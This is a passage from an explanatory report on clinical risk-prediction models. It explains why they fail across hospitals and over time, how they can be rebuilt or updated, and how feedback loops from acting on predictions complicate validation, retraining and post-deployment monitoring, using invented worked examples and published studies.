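| Changing times or codes in a record | One hospital's records, without outcomes | Dependence on local routines or coding | Routines nobody thought to change |
| Making readings critical or normal | One hospital's records, and a medical judgement about how risk should change | Predictions that ignore or misread a vital sign | Accuracy, and the effect of treatment |
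| Worst case over a chosen change | One hospital's records, with outcomes | A large loss from a limited change in practice | Larger changes, and situations absent from the data |
| Estimate for a particular hospital | The original hospital's records with some outcomes, and the new hospital's without | A loss from a different mix of patients | Different outcomes in similar patients |
| Dividing an observed loss | Both hospitals' records, with outcomes | Whether patients or outcomes caused the loss | Why the outcomes differ |

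For the pneumonia model, the easiest test would have been the most useful. Changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record lowers the predicted risk of death from 10.6% to 7.4%, a drop any lung doctor would question. The test reveals this problem even though the model's predictions match Hospital A's death rates exactly.

A worst-case test of treatment policy would require a record of who received intensive care, which the original pneumonia data did not include. Even with that record, the result would depend on how large a change in treatment the test allowed. Only 10% of Hospital A's asthmatics go without intensive care, so allowing that share to double gives a death rate of 8.8%, not far from the model's 7.4%. At Hospital B, 80% go without it, so researchers would have to allow an eightfold change to anticipate the 17.2% death rate there. They would have little reason to allow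 that much unless they already suspected that intensive care was keeping asthmatics alive.

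## Building and updating models for use in new hospitals

If a model depends on local practice, its developer can try to build a single version that works in every hospital without changes. Alternatively, each hospital can adjust or rebuild the model using its own records.

### Choosing predictors from a causal graph

The simplest way to build a model for use in any hospital is to leave out predictors that depend on local policy. Butler and colleagues recommend leaving donepezil prescriptions out of their dementia model because clinics prescribe the drug at different stages of the disease. The model would instead use p-tau217, a biological marker of Alzheimer's disease whose relation to severe dementia should be the same at every clinic.

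Leaving out predictors sometimes leaves nothing to predict from. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, but the records don't show who smokes:

smoking → lung cancer → chest pain

smoking → aspirin → chest pain

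Hospitals differ in how readily they give smokers aspirin, so aspirin use is an unreliable sign of smoking. If a model predicts cancer from aspirin use and chest pain, removing aspirin use does not make it reliable across hospitals. Aspirin relieves chest pain, so the link between pain and cancer also depends on who takes aspirin. Removing chest pain as well leaves the model with no predictors.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria propose a method called graph surgery, which keeps both predictors but takes the prescribing policy out of the calculation. Let T be cancer, C chest pain and A aspirin use. The predicted risk is then proportional to

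P(T) P(C | T, A)

The first term is how common cancer is. The second is how often people with and without cancer have chest pain, given their aspirin use. Neither depends on how doctors choose who gets aspirin.

In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients smoke. Lung cancer is present in 18% of smokers and 2% of nonsmokers. Among patients with cancer, 80% have chest pain if they haven't taken aspirin and 60% if they have. Among patients without cancer, 20% have chest pain if they haven't taken aspirin and 10% if they have. The developer trains both models at Hospital 1.

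| | Cancer risk with chest pain and aspirin | Cancer risk with chest pain, no aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, where 80% of smokers and 20% of others take aspirin | 51% | 18% |
| Hospital 2, where half of each group takes aspirin | 40% | 31% |
| Ordinary model | 51% | 18% |
| Graph surgery | 40% | 31% |

A graph surgery model trained at Hospital 2 would give the same predictions. These predictions are correct only where prescribing is unrelated to smoking, so the ordinary model is better at Hospital 1. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation. Ordinary regression was the most accurate method when prescribing policies were close to those in training, but its error grew quickly as the policies differed more from them.

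The evidence from real data is thin and does not involve patients. The researchers predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, and graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight test seasons. Graph surgery also requires a causal graph. *I-SPEC* (2020) points out that graph-based methods assume researchers know the full graph, and proposes a way to avoid that assumption. Butler and colleagues accept that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete.

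### What a discarded predictor is worth

Hospital B, where doctors order a lactate test mainly when they suspect sepsis, illustrates what a developer loses by discarding a useful predictor. Suppose that at every hospital, 60% of patients with sepsis and 20% of other patients have a fever, whether or not doctors order the test. Two models are trained on Hospital B's records, one using fever and the test order and the other using only fever. Each hospital in the table has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis.

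| Hospital | Fever and order: AUROC | Fever and order: predicted cases | Fever only: AUROC | Fever only: predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, which tests on suspicion | 0.87 | 100 | 0.70 | 100 |
| C, which tests everyone | 0.70 | 381 | 0.70 | 100 |
| D, which tests a random half | 0.60 | 209 | 0.70 | 100 |

The fever model performs equally well at every hospital, but at Hospital B its AUROC is 0.17 lower than that of the model with both predictors. If staff act on predicted risks above 20%, the model with both predictors flags 160 of Hospital B's patients, 70 of whom have sepsis. The fever model flags 240, 60 of whom have sepsis.

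The model with both predictors misses all 30 patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, while the model that uses only fever flags 18 of them. Discarding the order therefore makes the model more useful for alerting clinicians to sepsis, although it becomes less useful for planning beds.

Butler and colleagues also note that unstable predictors can still be useful. If prescribing differs only slightly between clinics, a dementia model that includes donepezil may still be more accurate than one without it. A developer with data from the new clinic can also keep the predictor and reweight the training data to match the clinic's prescribing.

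### Training for relations that hold across hospitals

Researchers who can't draw a reliable graph can look for stable relations in the records of several hospitals. Ordinary training pools all the patients and minimises the average error. Most robust methods add a penalty:

average error + λ × (a measure of difference between hospitals)

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and a larger λ enforces more similarity. Invariant risk minimisation learns a summary of each patient's data from which the same formula gives the best predictions at every hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues explain that CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in how a network's internal values vary together. Group distributionally robust optimisation has no similarity penalty and minimises the error at the training hospital where it is highest.

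Robust methods, which keep relations that hold across all the training hospitals, can remove the effect of a local treatment practice only if those hospitals differ in it. If every one of them gave intensive care to 90% of asthmatics with pneumonia, asthma would predict survival at all of them, and a robust method would keep it as a predictor.

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with seven robust methods for predicting death in hospital. They used data from 30,680 American intensive care patients, training models on three regions and testing them on the South. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.879, and the robust methods gave between 0.856 and 0.876. A model trained only on southern patients scored 0.852, so there was no drop in performance for the robust methods to correct. On chest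 X-rays, where performance did drop, none of them consistently beat ordinary training.

The researchers then added a misleading predictor, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 10% of patients on average in the training regions and for 90% in the South. The AUROC fell to 0.305 with ordinary training and reached only 0.400 with the best robust method, compared with 0.879 without the misleading predictor.

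The researchers got a much larger improvement by changing how they selected the final model. They chose the version that did best at a separate group of hospitals, where the added predictor was wrong half the time, instead of the version that did best in the training regions. This raised the score for ordinary training from 0.305 to 0.678. They had designed that group to fall between the training regions and the South, and a real developer could not count on having one. Still, setting aside one hospital for model selection is easy and seems worth doing.

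In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested robust training on later years instead of other regions. They trained models on Boston intensive care patients from 2008 to 2016 to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and ventilator use, then tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. Robust training did about as well as ordinary training, even when it could also use data from up to 1,500 later patients without their outcomes. Tuning mostly produced values of λ too small to matter, and larger values gave no improvement.

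Some training methods have had success at new hospitals. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses a method that penalises errors that a chosen "anchor" variable can predict. This often improved accuracy at new intensive care sites, especially those most unlike the training sites, though the choice of anchor remains subjective. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (2026) cites another study in which robust training worked across hospitals for predicting readmission of patients with diabetes.

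### A larger gain in 2026

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, report a clearer improvement. They trained networks to predict death, readmission and sudden deterioration using data from three hospital systems, then tested them on a fourth. Their method penalises patient summaries from which a second network can identify the hospital, and adds another penalty that resembles invariant risk minimisation.

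At the fourth hospital system, AUROC was 0.842 and calibration error was 0.039, compared with 0.819 and 0.055 for ordinary training. Performance at the training hospitals did not decline.

The paper does not name the hospital systems, give the number of patients, or report confidence intervals. Only one system served as the new hospital. In the 2021 comparison, repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of up to 0.02 in AUROC, so some of the 0.023 gain could be due to chance.

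The baselines were ordinary training and two kinds of pretraining, and did not include an established robust method. However, Zhang and Li also tested their method with only one penalty at a time, which makes it similar to older methods. These versions had AUROCs of 0.831 and 0.834, both higher than that of ordinary training.

These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found no performance loss to correct in their intensive care data, and Guo, Pfohl and colleagues studied one hospital over time. In the 2026 experiment, ordinary training gave a score of 0.865 at the training hospitals and 0.819 at the new one, which left room for improvement. Without a model trained at the new hospital, we can't tell how much of that drop came from patients whose outcomes were harder to predict. Robust training may help when hospitals differ a lot, but a result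 from one unnamed hospital system is not enough reason to expect a similar gain elsewhere.

The method also assumes that a hospital's practices affect its records but not its patients' outcomes. This is reasonable for a practice like the time of day blood tests are done, but false for intensive care, which does affect outcomes. If the penalty removed all information about the hospital from the patient summaries, the average predicted risk would be the same at every hospital, even if one had twice the death rate of another.

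### Pretraining on large record collections

Developers can also start with a network pretrained on a very large number of records. The network learns without outcome labels, for example by predicting which codes will appear in a patient's record the next day. Developers then train a smaller model to predict the outcome from the network's summary of each patient.

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared networks pretrained on the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients with a simpler model that used lists of the codes in each record. Among outcomes for which accuracy fell over time, average AUROC dropped by 3% after five to nine years with a pretrained transformer and by 7% with the simpler model. Larger pretraining sets gave better results, but they also included more recent years, so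 size may not be the only reason.

Moving a model to another hospital is harder. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applied a model pretrained at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, to patients in Boston. The model had no matching code for 69.8% of the Boston entries, but its average AUROC over 13 tasks was still 0.815, compared with 0.842 for models trained from scratch in Boston. This kind of model normally still needs a small outcome model fitted to local patients, so it probably would not reach 0.815 without local data.

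*PULSE-ICU* (2025), pretrained on Boston intensive care records, had an average AUROC of only about 0.65 on outside data without adaptation. With 1% of the labelled data from a Swiss database, its AUROC there was between 0.812 and 0.861. With 30% of the local data, it beat networks trained from scratch on all the local data, except on the American database eICU. Pretraining therefore seems to reduce the local data a hospital needs, but not eliminate it. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, is less optimistic and reads recent benchmarks as showing a smaller advantage where labels are scarce.

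None of these studies tested a change in treatment practice by itself, and there is reason to doubt that pretraining would help with one. A model pretrained to predict the next day's codes learns the hospital's treatment policy, because those codes include the drugs and tests that doctors order. The models that simulate patient timelines learned doctors' prescribing habits in the same way. Zheng warns that pretraining on raw records can build testing and billing habits into a model.

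Zhang and Li's results support this warning. A simple classifier identified the hospital from a pretrained network's patient summaries 78% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary training and 40% for Zhang and Li's own method. At the new hospital, the pretrained network had an AUROC of 0.812, slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Recalibrating, refitting and fine-tuning

A hospital that adjusts a model for itself can change a little or a lot. Recalibration keeps the model's weights and adjusts only the baseline, a, and sometimes the slope, b:

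new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Refitting re-estimates every weight from local patient data. Fine-tuning starts with the original weights and trains them further on local data, usually stopping before they change much.

These options need very different amounts of data. In the pneumonia example, the invented Hospital B rarely gives intensive care, and 10% of its pneumonia patients have asthma. The death rate is 11.3% overall and 17.2% among asthmatics. With 1,000 patients, the estimated overall rate will usually be within 2 percentage points of the truth, which is good enough to adjust the baseline. But only 100 of those patients have asthma, so the estimate of their death rate could be anywhere from 10% to 25%. Getting that estimate within 2 points would take about 14,000 pneumonia patients, and a real model has many effects like that of asthma to estimate.

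A hospital with too few patients to refit an outside model can combine the model with its own data. The 2025 anchor regression study recommends starting from the outside model's predictions and moving away from them as local data accumulate. Suppose Hospital A's model predicts that 7.4% of asthmatics will die, and Hospital B gives this prediction as much weight as 50 of its own asthmatics. After Hospital B has recorded outcomes for 50 asthmatics, its estimate will be halfway between 7.4% and the death rate it has observed.

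| Hospital B's pneumonia patients | Asthmatics | Deaths among asthmatics | Local estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 172 | 17.2% | 16.7% |

The combined estimate is too low at first because Hospital A's prediction is wrong for Hospital B, but it is steadier than the local estimate. For example, there is about a 15% chance that none of the first 10 asthmatics would die, in which case the local estimate would be 0% and the combined one 6%.

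The study groups hospitals by how many local patients they have. When a hospital has few, a model trained elsewhere works best unchanged. When it has more, adapting that model works better, and when it has enough, the outside data no longer help. Researchers can find which group a hospital belongs to by checking how many local patients it takes to train a new model that performs as well as the outside one.

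A model that performs poorly at a new hospital may not need refitting for every patient. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares a new hospital's patients with those in the training data. Prediction errors grew as patients became less similar to the training patients, and results for well-matched patients could differ from the overall result. A hospital could trust a model more for some patients than for others. But this comparison would not reveal a difference in treatment policy.

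### Choosing among published models

A hospital may find it easier to choose a better model than to adjust a bad one. Bertsimas and colleagues propose choosing the published model whose original patients had the average outcome closest to that of the hospital's own patients. They tested this at six surgical centres in a study of colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62%.

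For every centre in that analysis, the model from the most similar centre had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error. A model from Johns Hopkins, where recurrence was common, had an average error below 10 percentage points at two other high-risk centres. At Graz, where recurrence was much less common, its error was nearly 35 points.

The method needs only an average outcome, which even a small hospital can estimate if it has followed some patients for five years. The chosen model may be well calibrated but still not be useful. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, another low-risk centre, but it gave nearly everyone there a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should get chemotherapy would have been little better than treating everybody.

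A hospital that rarely gives asthmatics intensive care can also have the same average outcome as one whose asthmatics have worse lungs, so the method could treat the two as a perfect match.

Bertsimas and colleagues also tried to build a model that would perform well on average across centres. They reweighted each training centre's patients so that the spread of predicted risks roughly matched what a published meta-analysis would suggest. Among patients who had surgery alone, reweighting improved average calibration at the other centres for models trained at three of the five centres. Among those who also had chemotherapy, it did so for four of the five. The ranking of patients hardly changed. The improvement is modest, but the method needs no patient records from other hospitals.

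### Can small hospitals keep refitting?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is permanently validated, because patients, care and measurements keep changing. If so, every hospital should keep testing its model and update it when necessary.

When practice has changed, old data are a poor substitute for recent data. In the study of Boston patients by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, the AUROC of a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 fell by 0.090 when tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For most outcomes, a model trained only on patients from 2017 to 2019 had a higher AUROC, by up to 0.071, than one trained on 2008 to 2016, although it had fewer than half as many training patients.

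A small hospital may not have enough recent data to refit a model. If it treats 500 pneumonia patients a year, collecting the 14,000 that Hospital B needed would take 28 years, and the earliest records would be useless well before then. The hospital also needs staff who can refit the model and must test each new version. Butler and colleagues add that updating takes computing power and can raise privacy problems, since a retrained network may memorise personal information.

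Hospitals have good reason to test their models continually, but that doesn't mean every hospital should build its own. A small hospital would usually do better to choose a model from a similar place, check its predictions against recent patients, and adjust only the baseline if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Small hospitals that treat patients similarly could also refit a model together. Large hospitals have enough data to do more, but fitting a model closely to local records also has a drawback.

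### Refitting relearns local habits

Suppose Hospital A, which gives intensive care to most asthmatics with pneumonia, buys a model trained at Hospital B. The model predicts a 17.2% risk of death for asthmatics and 10.6% for other patients, so it correctly ranks asthmatics as more vulnerable. But only 7.4% of Hospital A's asthmatics die. The imported model has an AUROC of 0.45 on the 2,000 patients, half of them asthmatics, used earlier to test Hospital A's own model.

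When Hospital A's analysts refit the model, its AUROC rises to 0.55 and its calibration becomes perfect. The update is a success by every ordinary measure, but the model now predicts that asthmatics are at lower risk than everyone else, the same rule that worried the doctors in the 1990s.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues saw the same thing when they added their misleading predictor. In the South, where it was wrong for 90% of patients, a locally trained model could reverse it and had an AUROC of 0.963. Zhang and colleagues note that this model relied completely on the false predictor and would do very badly elsewhere. Their robust methods were meant to remove this kind of pattern.

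Relearning local habits does no harm if the hospital only wants forecasts under its current care, as when it retrains a sepsis model to plan staffing. But if doctors use the predictions to decide who gets intensive care, the hospital has to refit a model of the risk without intensive care, which requires far more data. At Hospital A, only 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and only 10% of those go without intensive care. Even if doctors chose at random which asthma patients went without it, estimating the 20% risk for those patients to within 2 percentage points would require data on about 154,000 pneumonia patients.

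## When using the model changes care and outcomes

Hospital A's refitted pneumonia model learned a treatment policy that doctors had already chosen. Once doctors act on a model's scores, the scores become part of the treatment policy and change the outcomes that researchers use to judge and retrain the model. Researchers call this performative prediction.

### Prevented outcomes look like errors

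*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

In an invented example, a model flags 200 of a ward's 1,000 patients. Without alerts, 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others go into shock. When staff act on the alerts, the flagged patients' risk falls to 10%.

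| | Shock among 200 flagged | Shock among 800 others | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without alerts | 80 | 40 | 0.77 |
| With alerts | 20 | 40 | 0.57 |

The alerts halve the number of cases, but the model now looks only slightly better than guessing. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might switch the model off, and the 60 cases that the alerts had been preventing would then occur. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate.

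### Withheld treatment looks like accuracy

The error is reversed when doctors use a score to decide who goes without treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them.

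Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the treatment centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these patients had benefited most from radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUROC, here for predicting survival. There are 100 patients of each kind.

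| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only (the model's policy) | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 55 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Nobody | 55 | 20 | 0.69 |

The model's policy halves the use of radiotherapy and raises the AUROC, but leads to 20 extra deaths. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would also have halved the use of radiotherapy, with five extra deaths instead of 20, but the AUROC would have fallen slightly.

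Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume in their proof that the centre used to treat everyone or no one, that it now treats only patients whose predicted outcome is above a cut-off, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, which divides patients into two groups, and treatment changes for only one of them. If the group with the worse outlook loses a treatment that works, the gap between the groups' outcomes widens and the model ranks patients better.

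AUROC can also rise when a policy helps patients. If the centre had previously treated nobody, the same policy would have raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71 and saved five lives. Interpreting the change requires knowing whom the centre treated before.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so a model that passes external validation can still harm patients. In simulations, the AUROC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even without extreme treatment effects. These results show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies to future work.

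Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre, where the model predicted that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 did. The paper's other main result is that, under the same assumptions, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, each group's outcomes must be the same as before. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the change did not affect the outcome.

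Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. If radiotherapy had done nothing for fast-growing tumours, stopping it would have left calibration intact and spared patients the side effects. But unchanged calibration is no evidence that a model has saved lives, although a hospital might well take it as good news.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

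When a model seems to have deteriorated, the usual remedy is to retrain it. On the ward with shock alerts, the retrained model would predict a 10% risk for flagged patients, which is accurate only while staff keep responding to the alerts.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out what happens if a hospital does this repeatedly. Let h(r) be the risk that patients turn out to have when staff act on a score of r. Each new version of the score is then

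rₙ₊₁ = h(rₙ)

A higher score prompts more treatment, so h falls as r rises.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk if nobody acts. At one hospital, staff treat the group whenever its score is above 20%, which lowers the risk to 10%. At another, staff do more as the score rises, lowering the risk by 5 percentage points for every 10 percentage points in the score. Both hospitals retrain their models every year on the latest year's outcomes.

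| Version of the model | Score, treatment above 20% | Score, treatment by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 27.5% |

The first hospital treats these patients one year and neglects them the next. At the second hospital, the score settles at about 27%, which correctly predicts patients' risk under the care that score prompts. That figure would mislead a doctor who wants to know the risk without treatment, as would every second version of the model at the first hospital. Real scores would probably swing less, because staff look at patients as well as scores and hospitals often retrain models on several years of data.

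If doctors use the score to withhold treatment, retraining the model perpetuates its errors. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to choose which patients get ECMO (heart and lung support). It gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients die without it, and the retrained model lowers their chance to 0%. The model has caused a violation of positivity because these patients never receive ECMO, so even if ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will never show it.

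Researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated several versions of the problem on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retraining. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital was already using a kidney injury model, presumably because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors would respond, so losses in practice could differ.

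One remedy, proposed in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), is for doctors to treat a share of patients without seeing the score, and for the hospital to retrain the model on those patients. A larger holdout set gives a better model but denies more people the benefit of the current one, and the paper gives methods for choosing the set's size. Withholding the score is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps.

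*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests instead giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. That would slow the ECMO spiral, but if doctors had withheld ECMO from every transplant patient because of the score, only old data would be left. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) derives conditions under which researchers can retrain a model to predict patients' risk under the care they would have received without the model.

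### Monitoring has to track treatment

Suppose shock among the ward's flagged patients falls from 40% to 10%. The alerts may have worked, the hospital may have started admitting healthier patients, or a change in the record system may have led the model to flag the wrong people. To distinguish between these explanations, the hospital needs to know which patients staff treated and whether they did so because of the score. The reason for treatment is harder to establish, since staff would have treated some of the flagged patients anyway. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems start tracking the patients whom predictions affect.

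A simple approach is to monitor only the patients who received standard care. Overall measures such as AUROC then have the same kind of bias as when a model is validated only on untreated patients. But *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the approach can work for calibration, where the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk.

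This is valid only if there is no unmeasured confounding or the bias it causes stays constant over time. Suppose doctors always pick out the sickest of the patients who score 40%, so that only 25% of the rest have the outcome. The 25% is a biased estimate of the model's accuracy, but if it rises to 35% while doctors choose in the same way, something else has changed.

Doctors may change how they choose which patients to treat. As they come to trust an alert, they may treat more of the patients it flags, which will change the mix of patients left untreated. The assumption that doctors keep choosing in the same way is therefore least plausible in the first months of use, when a hospital most needs to monitor the model.

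Feng, Gossmann and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to monitor a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart keeps a running total of the gaps between predictions and outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. During the covid-19 pandemic, it raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six designs in a simulation. Their model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors can respond by booking a follow-up appointment after five days. A monitoring team could watch

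- the share of the model's positive and negative predictions that are correct,
- the same shares within subgroups of patients,
- or whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup.

For each of these, the team could let doctors decide who gets an appointment or assign appointments at random with known probabilities. The first two need inverse probability weighting, as in validation for treatments patients did not receive. The third does not, so a few patients with very large weights cannot dominate it.

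Checking for extreme predictions detected problems most reliably. A naive chart that ignored treatment was the fastest method when risk rose for every patient, but only because the appointments had already made the model look worse. In other cases it was among the slowest. Randomising appointments sped up detection when risk changed among patients with an appointment but slowed it when risk changed among those without one, because without randomisation doctors gave most patients no appointment.

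The researchers suggest checking for extreme predictions without randomising, which would be far easier for a hospital. However, their simulation had no unmeasured confounding. In a real hospital, a doctor who books an appointment because a patient seems confused or lives alone could bias this chart, but not the randomised version.

### Finding out whether the model helps

Monitoring can show that a model's predictions have become wrong, but not whether using the model makes patients better off. To find that out, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors used the model's score with similar patients whose doctors did not.

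The most direct test of performativity is to randomise the predictions themselves. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign positive and negative predictions by coin toss and check whether outcomes differ. In the simplest case, where outcome rates are α₀ and α₁ and s is their sum, the number needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

By this calculation, detecting a difference between 20% and 15% requires about 440 patients per group, and detecting one between 20% and 19% requires about 12,000. These numbers are too small for a clinical study, because the expected result would only just reach significance and the study would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many patients. Hospitals also could hardly justify showing doctors random predictions about sick patients.

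Researchers can test whether a model changes outcomes by randomising which clinicians see its scores. Cluster-randomised trials assign the model to whole wards or hospitals, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start treating others differently. NEJM Journal Watch describes such a trial of a warning system based on nurses' real-time notes, covering about 60,000 admissions to 74 units in two health systems. In the units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. In another trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, doctors received warnings based on ECGs. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that these warnings significantly reduced deaths within 90 days.

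These are good reasons to think that some alerts save lives. We can infer little from them about other alerts, because a trial tests a model together with the staff's response to it, and warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results. Trials can also take years, and the hospital may have replaced the model by the time they end.

A staged introduction is often more practical. Hospitals start using the model one after another, and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting. At the waiting hospitals, the software can calculate scores without showing them. This separates the model's effect from changes that affect every hospital at once. The comparison works best if the order is random. If the best-staffed hospitals go first, their patients may do better because of the staffing rather than the model.

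#### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A hospital that already uses an alert everywhere can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, an approach called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 65, patients scoring 64 and 66 are nearly alike, but only the patient scoring 66 sets off an alert. Researchers at Stanford used this approach with 9,938 patients to study Epic's Deterioration Index, a score updated every 15 minutes, according to The Hospitalist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the alert was associated with fewer escalations in care, and that recorded patient traits did not change abruptly at the threshold.

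This is fairly strong evidence for patients scoring near 65, but it doesn't show what the alert does for someone scoring 90. Escalation is also partly a staff decision, so a drop in escalations is less convincing than a drop in deaths would be.

The method normally requires the model and the threshold to stay fixed. If the hospital updates either using earlier patients' results, one patient's treatment can affect whether the next patient gets an alert. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) deal with this by calculating the score each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold. They then compare patients who have similar scores across all versions.

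In one simulation, a clinic referred patients for preventive heart care and adjusted its referral threshold after every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%. The threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. Referral actually raised attendance by 24.7 percentage points, and the method estimated 24.0, plus or minus about 5. A hospital using the method has to keep every old version of its model. The method also assumes that everyone above the threshold gets the intervention and nobody below it does, so it suits automatic referrals much better than alerts that doctors can ignore.

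#### Fewer deaths in eleven hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports on a study in *NEJM AI* of an early warning system for more than 23,000 high-risk patients at 11 of its New Jersey hospitals. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, or about one fewer death for every 22 patients. With so many patients, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

A fall in the death rate over time has other possible causes, though, such as better staffing, new treatments or a milder winter. The rate could also fall because different patients are counted as high-risk. If an alert system leads nurses to measure vital signs more often, more patients with mild illness may reach the high-risk threshold at some point. For every 1,000 original high-risk patients, adding 331 whose death rate was 5% would lower the overall rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without saving anyone. Comparing deaths among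 all admitted patients would avoid this problem.

The result is evidence that deaths fell among flagged patients while the hospitals used the system, and it makes it plausible that the system helped. It can't establish that the system caused the whole fall. It is even weaker evidence that the model's accuracy did, since a new response team might save lives with a cruder score.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

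The US Food and Drug Administration's two sets of guiding principles, on machine learning in medical devices and on planned changes to such devices, both call for monitoring after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues judge that this monitoring centres on predictive performance, and find the same focus in the European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. A hospital could follow all of this guidance and still miss the harm at the imaginary cancer centre, because the AUROC rose there.

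These documents are non-binding guidance, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to plan and carry out surveillance of their products on the market, including software that counts as a medical device. The EU's AI Act contains further monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply to medical devices.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, the reporting standard for studies of prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance. Practice falls short of even the existing guidance. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for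 surveillance after deployment.
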